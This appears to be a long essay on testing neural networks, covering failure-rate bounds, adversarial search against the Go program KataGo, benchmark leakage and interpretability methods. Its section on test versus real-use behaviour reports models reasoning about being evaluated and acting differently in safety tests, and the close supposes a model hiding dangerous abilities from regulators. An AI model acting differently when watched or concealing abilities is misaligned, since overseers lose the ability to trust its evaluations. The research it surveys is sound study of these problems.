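Examples in the prompt can show a model what the task is. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people beat language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. The people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples should be easier than the test questions or differ from them in structure, because otherwise the model could copy a pattern. When examples make no difference, as with Llama 3 8B and the irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp, it is less likely that the model failed because it misunderstood the instructions.

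The last control is to train the network briefly on a small number of altered examples, then measure its accuracy on new altered examples and on the original test. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed this in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* as a way to tell a gap in the training data from a weakness in the model. If accuracy improves on the altered examples and stays about the same on the original test, the network probably hadn't seen enough cases of that kind. If accuracy on the altered examples barely changes, the problem is more likely to lie in the model. If it improves but accuracy on the original test falls, the network may have replaced its old rule with one that works only on the altered examples.

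Training the network on altered examples changes it, so if its performance then recovers, that shows what it can learn rather than what it could already do. The new examples can also teach it a new shortcut, as some did when BERT was trained on sentence pairs like those in HANS. The tester therefore needs to keep some kinds of altered example out of the training entirely, as well as some individual examples of the kinds that are included.

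### When the excuses should stop

With so many possible excuses, a defender could protect any claim of ability from any result, and the claim would then predict nothing. They could blame a failure on the prompt, then blame a failure with a better prompt on too little time, and so on.

Explaining a failure by something other than inability is useful only if the explanation makes a prediction that could turn out false. For example, if someone claims that a model can count letters but miscounts because tokens hide them, the model should count correctly when the letters are separated. If it still miscounts, that explanation fails, and the person defending the model should not replace it with another that has no evidence. Ideally, testers and defenders would agree before the experiment which change should restore performance.

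The excuse must also concern something separate from the ability being tested, and it can be hard to tell whether it does. Language models did well on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", where the answer is MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, and performance fell. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which language models do badly without running code. Millière and Rathkopf treat counting as an auxiliary demand. But anyone solving this puzzle has to find the letter two places further on, so a critic could say that counting is part of the analogy. Numbering the letters in the prompt would show whether counting caused the errors, but the two sides would still have to agree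 on what "reasoning by analogy" includes before they could settle whether the models had that ability.

A claim of inability should name the network, the task, the amount of computation and any tools available. Evidence can support the claim "Opus 4.8 cannot do this calculation with 255 known conditions unless it runs code", and a later success in the same setup would refute it. "Language models cannot reason" is too vague to support or refute.

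The number of attempts limits how strongly we can claim that a model is unable to do a task. A model that succeeds 11% of the time will fail 25 times in a row about once in 20 tries, so 25 failures cannot establish that a model's success rate is zero. A model that succeeds 3% of the time will fail 100 times in a row about as often.

A failure is the best evidence of inability when it persists after the tester has removed each plausible obstacle, the problems are too short for small errors to build up, and the network passes matched problems that need everything except the ability in question. The evidence is stronger if the wrong answers follow a pattern that the missing ability would predict. BERT's results on HANS came close to meeting these conditions, since it handled ordinary sentence pairs in the same format and made the errors that the word-overlap rule predicts. But the results supported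 a claim about only that one trained copy, because some other copies did much better.

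## Deciding how much a pass shows

A pass is evidence that a network has an ability only to the extent that a network without the ability would probably have failed. For example, BERT was almost always right on the HANS sentence pairs for which the word-overlap rule works. McCoy and colleagues could not tell from this whether BERT understood the sentences, because a network that only compared words would have done equally well.

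In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that results that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was "practically incapable of finding flaws" with that claim. This is her minimum requirement for a severe test. She is discussing the claim that image networks recognise objects as people do, but the requirement applies equally to claims about a single network.

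One of her examples comes from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues. Networks learned to sort objects into categories that depended on how the parts were arranged, such as which part was on top. They did well on new objects with the familiar arrangements. But when the same parts swapped places, the networks still chose the old category. They had learned to recognise the parts and ignored the arrangement. The test with familiar arrangements could not have revealed this, because recognising the parts was enough to pass it.

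How severe a test is depends on what the network might be doing instead of using the ability being tested. Suppose a tester asks ten yes-or-no questions and requires ten right answers. A network that guesses has about a 0.1% chance of passing, so a pass is strong evidence against guessing. But if the right answer is always "yes", a network that says "yes" to everything is certain to pass. Adding a hundred more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, but adding some whose answer is "no" would. A tester should therefore list the ways a network could pass without the ability and, for each one, include some questions it would get wrong.

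Published passes may also be an unrepresentative sample. In a comment on Mayo's essay, Bowers complains that journals and conferences favour studies that find similarities between networks and people over those that find differences. Some of the rejected work he mentions is his own, so he is not neutral, but a similar preference for positive results is well known in other sciences.

### What a run without failures allows

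Even a severe test covers only some of the cases a network will meet. Suppose a network fails at an unknown rate p, and a tester runs n independent trials. The probability that none of them fails is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A network that fails more often than 1% of the time would therefore have less than a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. In general, setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

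p ≈ 3/n

If a network passes n trials without a failure, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. Thirty clean trials give a bound of about 10%, 300 give 1% and 3,000 give 0.1%. The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate, which could be far lower. But a clean run is weak evidence against rates below the bound. A network that fails 0.5% of the time has a 22% chance of passing 300 trials in a row, and at 10,000 requests a day it would fail about 50 times.

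A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 trials. The tester would need about 475 trials with only that one failure to bring the bound back to 1%. Deleting the failed question and reporting 299 clean trials would make the calculation meaningless.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases does not show that a treatment never causes the effect, and it advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. This also matters when testing networks, because a grading program can miss wrong answers. If it misses half of them at random, 300 trials with no recorded failure leave a bound of 2% on the failure rate.

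The trials must also be independent. A tester who asks 50 questions six times each has 300 answers, but a model that gets a question right once will often get it right every time. If repeating a question always gives the same result, there are only 50 independent trials, and the bound is 6%.

Most importantly, the bound holds only for inputs that come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the trials. The p in the formula is an average over that source, and another source may have a different average. Suppose one photograph in a thousand shows an animal in fog, and the farm network gets every foggy photograph wrong and all the others right. Its failure rate is 0.1%, so it has a 74% chance of passing 300 random trials. The bound of 1% is correct for that mixture of photographs, but the network could fail far more often on a farm where most mornings are foggy.

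### Sampling and searching

Random sampling estimates how often a network fails, but a tester who worries about rare failures can search for them directly. A worst-case search uses the results of earlier trials to choose inputs that are more likely to cause a failure. The two methods can give quite different results for the same network, as random and worst-case shifts of a few pixels did for the image network DINOv2.

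The contrast is much greater in the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), a second network learned to play against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but it had no access to the parameters and could make only legal moves.

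This opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. The opponent had found a particular kind of position that KataGo misjudged, but it was not good at Go in general and lost to human amateurs.

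Letting KataGo search for longer helped, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined so many continuations that a single move would take over an hour on a good home computer. The weakness also extended beyond one particular sequence of moves. A Go expert on the team studied the opponent's games and learned to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time, without any help from a computer.

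Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had reported the weakness. Those years of ordinary play were a very large sample, which showed accurately how KataGo does against ordinary opponents but gave almost no information about how it does against one looking for mistakes.

The attempts to repair KataGo show that passing a test against a known attack proves little. An earlier opponent had beaten KataGo by tricking it into ending the game too soon, so the researchers added a rule that prevented this. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) went further. In each of nine rounds, they trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then trained KataGo to beat that opponent.

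| Defence | Games KataGo lost to the known opponent | Games KataGo lost to a new or retrained opponent |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against ending the game too soon | 0 of 1,000 | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Ring positions added to training | 0 of 50 | 47% of 400 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 81% |

By the formula above, no losses in 1,000 games leave an upper bound of 0.3%. That bound was correct for games against the old opponent, and the next one won every game. (KataGo's thinking time varied between these tests. In the second row it had much more against the retrained opponent than against the known one, which should have helped it.)

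Further training on known attacks did not solve the problem. A version of KataGo from December 2023 lost 91% of its games to an opponent with a completely different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. This trick worked less well when KataGo had more time. After the developers added examples of the latest attacks, a version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to another opponent that used a larger ring. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a transformer to see whether KataGo's type of network was the cause, and ring attacks beat that program too.

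The defences made KataGo harder to exploit. New opponents needed more training to reach a given win rate, and the successful ones often did worse when KataGo had more time to think. Wang and colleagues consider it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing power to be practical. But training the opponent that won 81% of its games took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the network it beat.

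It is unclear how far these results apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. There is also a good argument that they should be unusually hard to beat, because KataGo plays far better than people, an opponent has a limited set of legal moves, and the program trains against an opponent that plays to win. If a program can have such a weakness under these conditions, testers have little reason to assume that other networks don't.

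A search that finds a failure proves that the failure exists, but not that it is common. Someone who wants to know how often a translation program will make mistakes on ordinary letters needs a random sample of letters. Someone who runs a fraud detector needs a search as well, because criminals will look for whatever gets past it. If the search finds nothing, how much that shows depends on how thorough the search was, so the tester should report how much effort went into it and what access the searcher had. After any repair, the tester has to run a new search, since repeating the old attack tests only whether the network can now handle that attack.

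### Training on the tested condition

The same problem affects tests that involve no opponent. Once developers know which changes a test uses, they can train a network on those changes. The network may then pass without gaining the general ability the test was meant to measure.

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, measured how narrow the benefit of such training can be. They trained copies of a ResNet-50 network from scratch to sort photographs into 16 categories, a task where guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each copy was trained on one kind of image, such as low-contrast, blurred or noisy photographs, and then tested on all the kinds. The copies did very well on the distortion they had trained on, but on other distortions they were sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a copy trained only on clean photographs.

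Two of the distortions were types of noise that look similar. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel. A network trained on either type performed close to chance on the other.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not fix this. The team trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out one kind of noise. Both became accurate on all eight, but they classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly when tested on the noise they had not seen. The images were still recognisable, because a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

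A tester who had examined one of these networks only on the eight familiar kinds of distortion would have seen it pass every test, and could reasonably have concluded that it copes with degraded images. These networks date from 2018 and had fairly little training data. It is harder to know whether a distortion is new to recent networks, which learn from huge web collections. A pass is most informative when the tester knows that the network was not trained on the tested change, which is why Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

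### Leaked questions

A language model's training data may include the test questions, because public tests get copied across the web and developers train their models on much of the web. A right answer to a leaked question may come from memory, so it is weak evidence that the model could have worked it out. MetaMath-13B was an extreme case in the 2025 MATH-Perturb study. It had an advantage on problems from its training set, but simple edits to those problems removed it.

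*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) looked for leaks in the multiple-choice test MMLU. The study sampled 513 questions, classed 13.8% as contaminated, and estimated that leaks had raised accuracy by three to five percentage points, depending on the subject. It also reworded 100 questions so that they referred to things indirectly, and the accuracy of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, fell by an average of 7.0 points. In law and ethics it fell by 19.8 points. The rewording result is less convincing than the first because indirect questions may be harder. The 100 questions were also spread over six subjects, so the figures for law and ethics are based on very few questions.

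More direct evidence comes from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), which examined 20 tests in November 2026. Some base models, which have had only the first and most general stage of training, could reproduce whole test questions and their official answers when neither was in the prompt. Giving no credit for these questions substantially lowered some models' scores and changed the ranking.

Giving no credit for leaked questions is a harsh correction, because a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorised. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and 20 of those 80 had leaked. With no credit for the leaked questions, it scores 60%. Leaving them out gives 60 of the remaining 80, or 75%. The 75% is a better estimate of how the model does on questions it has not seen, provided the leaked questions were about as hard as the others. Both figures are still too high if the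 search for leaks missed some, and a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it.

*M-GATE* (2026) points out that testers can sometimes detect a leak after it happens, but cannot undo it. M-GATE, a test of grammar and translation in several languages, keeps its questions private and publishes only the scores and some sample items. As a result, outsiders cannot check the answer key, and faulty keys are common. The privacy is also incomplete, because to test a commercial model, the tester usually has to send the questions to the company that runs it and trust the company not to train on them.

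Passing a test is weaker evidence if developers use the test to choose between networks, even if the test is kept secret. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a network, each of which fails 1% of the time, and gives each one 300 separate trials. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing all its trials, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 63%. If the developer releases that version and advertises its perfect record, the bound of 3/n on its failure rate no longer holds with 95% confidence. The chosen version needs another 300 trials that were not used to choose it.

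Newly generated questions avoid some of these difficulties. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that writes new problems from existing source material, and reports a check for leaks in which the model had to fill in a hidden part of a question. A model should seldom manage this unless it has seen the question before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the missing part correctly much less often for the new problems than for those in established tests. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove a leak. The rate for new problems is a useful baseline.

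A second advantage of generated questions is that the tester can make as many as the bound requires. If a model answers 3,000 independent questions from one generator without a mistake, its failure rate on that generator's questions is probably below 0.1%. But the questions may all be alike in ways that matter. For example, templates like those of GSM-Symbolic can easily produce questions with new numbers, but a model that has memorised the method will answer all of them correctly.

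### Behaviour in a test and in use

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a pre-release test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of runs, whether it was being evaluated. This weakens any inference from a model's behaviour in tests to its behaviour in use.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. In both settings, the models were working on long tasks and had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for shifted its success rate substantially. Correct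 and incorrect descriptions shifted it in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

These results are evidence against the simple view that a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. They also make a pass harder to interpret, since a model that correctly guesses what the tester wants may pass because of that guess. The test situations were similar but not identical to those in real use, so some of the gap may come from differences in difficulty. A tester could reduce that doubt by rebuilding situations from real use as test items and checking whether the model makes the same decisions in both.

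## What input and output leave open about the mechanism

A model that behaves well in a test because it has inferred what the tester wants may give the same test answers as a model that would behave well anywhere. Similarly, two much simpler networks can give the same answer to every item in a test but compute it in different ways, so they may behave differently when conditions change.

### Closed or open outlines

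The study of closed and open outlines by Funke and colleagues shows how far tests can go towards identifying a network's method, because the team kept investigating after the first failures. A program drew the images, which were 256 pixels square, with black lines 2.5 pixels thick on a grey background. Each image contained a main outline with three to nine straight sides, which was either closed or had a gap of 20 to 50 pixels, and 10 to 25 distractors made of one or two line segments. To keep the two categories alike, the team made the images in pairs that had the same distractors and nearly the same outline apart from the gap.

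A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet was given a single output and trained on 14,000 drawings to classify them as "open" or "closed". Its accuracy of 99.95% on new drawings rules out guessing and memory of individual drawings, but doesn't show which property of the drawings the network relied on.

Funke and colleagues then ran the network on their 15 altered sets, each with 5,600 drawings. When they reset the cut-off for a set, they tried 100 values and kept the one that worked best on the same drawings they scored. This slightly favours the network, which makes a result near chance more convincing.

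| Accuracy | Altered sets |
|---|---|
| Stayed high (7 sets) | More sides; curved outlines 50 or 100 pixels across; no distractors; distractors with one long and one short line; an extra closed distractor with a dashed line; extra open, curved distractors |
| Fell moderately (2 sets) | Curved outlines 150 pixels across; lines with hard edges instead of smoothed ones |
| Fell to chance or nearly so (6 sets) | Three changes of line width; two changes of line colour; dashed, curved outlines |

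A tester who had used only the first seven sets could reasonably have concluded that the network had learned what a closed outline is. Those results exclude some simpler rules, such as one that works only for straight sides. The results on the last six sets show that the network's method does not work for all lines regardless of their appearance.

The failures still have at least two explanations. The network may have no general way of telling whether an outline closes. Or it may have one that relies on earlier steps which respond only to thin dark lines, so a white outline never reaches the check for a gap. Funke and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove the network lacks the concept of a closed outline, since a network can have an ability and still perform badly. They also trained the network on drawings with photographs behind the lines, and its accuracy changed on some of the altered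 sets. Some of the failures may therefore reflect how uniform the original training drawings were.

### A network limited to small patches

Telling whether an outline is closed seems to require following it all the way round. To test this assumption, Funke and colleagues trained a second network on the same task: BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 that takes its evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels. It can combine evidence from all the patches, but it cannot follow a line from one patch to the next.

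BagNet still got close to 90% right, where guessing would give 50%. Following the outline is therefore unnecessary for doing well on these drawings.

BagNet's design also lets researchers see how much each patch counted towards "open" or "closed", which is much harder with ResNet-50. Patches that counted towards "open" often contained a short line with a loose end. The team made every distractor line at least 32 pixels long, so only the main outline had shorter lines, and a loose end on one of those meant a gap. The matched pairs could not remove this clue, because the gap created it.

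The altered sets show that ResNet-50 can't have depended heavily on the clue that BagNet used. In one of them, many distractors had one long and one short line, so short lines with loose ends appeared in closed drawings too. BagNet failed on this set, but ResNet-50 did well.

How ResNet-50 did it remains unknown. It may have followed the outline, used a different local clue or combined several. It was about ten points more accurate than BagNet on the ordinary drawings, so it must have correctly classified many that BagNet got wrong. Training could explain part of that difference, because BagNet trained for longer and on freshly generated drawings.

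Funke and colleagues used the same reasoning against a claim about feedback, in which later stages of a network send information back to earlier ones. Other researchers had found that networks without feedback could learn to judge how shapes were arranged but did poorly at judging whether two shapes were the same, and had concluded that feedback was probably important for same-or-different problems. Funke and colleagues trained ResNet-50, which has no feedback, on 23 visual problems of both kinds. With 28,000 training images, it scored above 90% on every problem, which is enough to show that feedback isn't necessary. With fewer images, its accuracy fell faster on the same-or-different problems, so those may well be harder to learn.

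### Two ways to add on a clock face

There will always be drawings that nobody has tested, and two methods that agree on the tested ones may disagree on the rest. A few artificial tasks have so few possible inputs that a tester can try them all. Even then, the answers may not identify the method, because different calculations can produce the same result.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 is 1. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions.

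The networks usually arranged the numbers in circles internally, but they used the circles in different ways. An ordinary clock face illustrates the two main methods. Measured clockwise from the top, the 10 is at 300° and the 3 is at 90°. A network using the "Clock" method adds the angles to get 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, the position of the 1. A network using the "Pizza" method finds the point halfway between the 10 and the 3, which lies on a line through the centre at 15° to the vertical. The halfway points for 11 and 2 and for 8 and 5, which also add up to 1 on a clock, lie on the same line. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer from the line that contains the halfway point.

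Small changes in a network's design could determine which method it learned, and some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method side by side. Two networks that answered all 3,481 questions correctly could therefore use different methods.

A network's method can also change for a long time before its test score does. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* describes this in the small networks mentioned earlier, whose memorised answers interfered with a general method. As they learned this kind of addition, these networks gradually developed the method of adding angles, but their accuracy on new questions rose abruptly only once training had removed the memorised answers.

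Clock and Pizza may not be different methods. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more general procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. Several numbers from 0 to 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. In the networks, each group of internal units similarly favours a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the groups favour. After adjusting for the different spacing of the numbers on each circle, McCracken and colleagues found that individual units from Clock and Pizza networks behaved in much the same way.

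Both papers can be right, because Zhong and colleagues describe how the networks combine two points on a circle, while McCracken and colleagues describe how they combine evidence from several circles. Whether two networks have "the same mechanism" depends on how detailed the comparison is. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, compare this to biology, where researchers study ecosystems, organs, cells or molecules according to what they want to explain, and no one level is the correct one.

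### Tests that separate two explanations

Clock and Pizza give the same answers, but their confidence should differ. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. The Pizza method should therefore work badly for numbers directly opposite each other.

Zhong and colleagues turned this into a prediction about the score that a network gives each possible answer before it picks the highest. For the numbers a and b and a possible answer c, the predicted scores are

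Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers on the circle, if they are in order. When c is the right answer, the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are. On an ordinary clock face, w is 30°, so the Pizza score is 0.97 for 6 plus 7, 0.71 for 11 plus 2 and only 0.26 for 10 plus 3, though all three have the same answer.

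The team tested the formulas on a network suspected of using the Pizza method, keeping one of its circles at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. Each part therefore had a weakness that was hidden in the complete network.

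A test can separate two explanations only if they predict different results. A standard formula from probability theory states how much a result E should change the odds between hypotheses H₁ and H₂:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)]

Suppose a tester considers it equally likely that ResNet-50 relied on short lines with loose ends (H₁) or on something else (H₂). Both hypotheses predict high accuracy on ordinary drawings, so that result leaves the odds at 1 to 1, however many drawings the tester uses. On the drawings with short lines in the distractors, the tester might give high accuracy a probability of 5% under H₁ and 80% under H₂. When the network does well on them, the odds become 16 to 1 in favour of H₂.

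These probabilities are invented, but the example shows why elimination rarely leaves a single mechanism. "Something else" includes every method nobody has thought of, and the result does not distinguish among them. The tester has to state a more specific hypothesis and find drawings for which its predictions differ from those of its rivals. Funke and colleagues mention one automatic way to find such inputs, which is to have a program construct images that make two candidate models respond differently.

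Patterns of error are often more informative than overall accuracy. Williams and colleagues recommend looking for behavioural "signatures" of particular methods, including where performance breaks down and what happens in unusual cases. BERT's errors on HANS, for example, followed the word-overlap rule.

### Changing the activity inside a network

Researchers with access to a network's parameters can also study its internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes on while the network processes an input. Reading this activity is not enough to explain the network's answers. In probing, a common method, researchers train a separate classifier to predict some property of the input from the internal activity. Millière and Buckner compare this to working out a word from the ripples made when its block letters are thrown into a pond. This might be possible with the right equipment, but the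 pond does nothing with the word. A network may likewise contain information that has no effect on its answers.

Researchers can test whether the network uses the information by changing it and checking how the output changes. Millière and Buckner give a simple example of one method, called activation patching. Researchers give a language model "The capital of France is" and store its internal activity. They then give it "The capital of Germany is", and it answers "Berlin". Finally, they repeat the sentence about Germany but replace one component's activity with its stored activity from the sentence about France. If the answer changes to "Paris", that component carries information that influences the model's choice of capital.

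Changing a model's internal activity can separate explanations that predict the same answer to an ordinary question. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model might first identify Texas and then its capital, or it might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the internal activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer. The model may also have such an association, but the step through Texas affected its answer.

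These experiments depend on behavioural tests. Researchers judge whether a change had an effect by looking at the model's output, and they need to know what the model normally does before they can explain it. A stress test may also reveal the behaviour that needs explaining. Williams and colleagues therefore consider it misleading to treat behavioural and internal methods as rivals.

Researchers also need to test their explanation on a wide range of inputs. A component that switches the answer from Berlin to Paris may not do the same for a question about Peru, or for a question in different words. Researchers can make many such changes and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. If it matches in 180 of 200 cases, the explanation is 90% accurate for that set, but its accuracy could be lower for a different set of questions.

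Millière and Buckner point out that internal methods usually require full access to a model's parameters, which outside researchers do not have for many leading models, and that some need enormous computing power. The results can also mislead. For example, switching off one part of a network may disturb many functions at once, because networks often spread a piece of information across many units and use each unit for several purposes.

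### Tracing failures to causes in a small task

Even with full access to a network, researchers seldom know which intermediate steps a task requires, so they struggle to tell which one went wrong. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoids this problem by using a small task in which every step has a known right answer. The paper uses "jagged competence" to mean a low average error combined with failures on particular inputs.

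The network receives a series of boards, each with four weights distributed among five slots. A board counts as low if the total weight in the first slot is at most 1, high if it is at least 2, and neutral otherwise. A hidden switch is off at the start. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The probabilities that the next board will be low, neutral or high are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The network has to predict these probabilities, so it must distinguish the three kinds of board and keep track of the switch.

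On ordinary series of boards, the networks' average error was at most 0.0003 bits, compared with 0.0135 for a predictor that knew only the current board. Tsiokos then constructed series in which a high or low board preceded up to eight neutral ones. In each of three training runs, the largest error was about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The two correct sets of probabilities are exactly 0.25 apart by this measure, so the networks' worst predictions were about as wrong as if they had the switch in the wrong position.

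Tsiokos also trained networks with such series included and checked them on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. Three of these networks put 58, 328 and 87 boards in the wrong category. Between 88% and 100% of the mistakes were on boards whose first-slot total is right next to a boundary between categories, though fewer than 4% of all boards have such a total.

To look for causes, Tsiokos trained pairs of networks that were identical except for one feature. The table gives the number of boards in the wrong category for each of three runs.

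| Feature changed | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| The network learns from the exact probabilities instead of from sampled outcomes | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| A network that also calculates the slot totals uses them in its prediction | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| The network receives exact totals with a separate input for each possible value, instead of as a number | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

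The last two changes helped in every run, so the format of the totals and their connection to the prediction mattered, not just their presence. Training on exact probabilities helped in two runs but made the third worse, so noise in the training data can't be the whole explanation.

The study also gives a practical example of the pond problem. A probe recovered the first-slot total for 97% to 98% of boards from networks that still failed on the constructed series. In a related task, Tsiokos replaced the internal activity for one slot to test whether the networks used the totals. In 188 to 436 of 1,024 attempts, the replacement also disturbed the total for another slot, so the experiment could not settle the question.

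These experiments show which features of training and design affect the errors, but not what procedure the network follows. Of 42 series with errors above the study's limit, Tsiokos could link 20 to a misclassified board and three to a fault in carrying information from one board to the next, which left 19 unexplained. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and each condition had three training runs. Whether the same causes matter in large models is untested, and the constructed series do not show how often such failures would occur in ordinary use.

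### When inputs and outputs are enough

Many decisions about a network don't require knowing its mechanism. A clinic considering a network for detecting eye disease needs to know how often the network will be wrong about the clinic's own patients, photographed with the clinic's camera. The clinic can estimate that error rate from a large random sample of such cases, however the network works internally. A detailed account of the mechanism without an error rate would be much less useful.

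Knowing the mechanism matters more when the network will face untested conditions. Someone who knew that BagNet relied on short lines with loose ends could have predicted that it would fail when the distractors also had such lines. A buyer with similar knowledge would know which changes to test first, but would still need to run the tests to find out how much each change reduced performance.

Claims about what a network understands are also harder to support from answers alone. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) discuss GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It did well on stories psychologists use to test whether children understand that other people can have false beliefs, but much worse when the stories were slightly changed. Millière and Buckner argue that such tests rely on assumptions about human minds that may not hold for language models, so research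 on models' abilities should look at mechanisms too. This is a good reason not to treat a high score as proof of understanding. But the evidence against GPT-3 came from a better behavioural test, without access to the model's internal activity.

Behavioural tests are weakest when a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour because of it. Williams and colleagues call detecting hidden deception one of the main hopes for internal methods. They also give three hypothetical examples of internal processes that withhold information. One hides dangerous abilities from regulators, another keeps public figures' home addresses private, and the third withholds a diagnosis from users with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A method that detected only that the model was withholding something would not distinguish between these processes, so people would still have to decide which of them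 the model should have.
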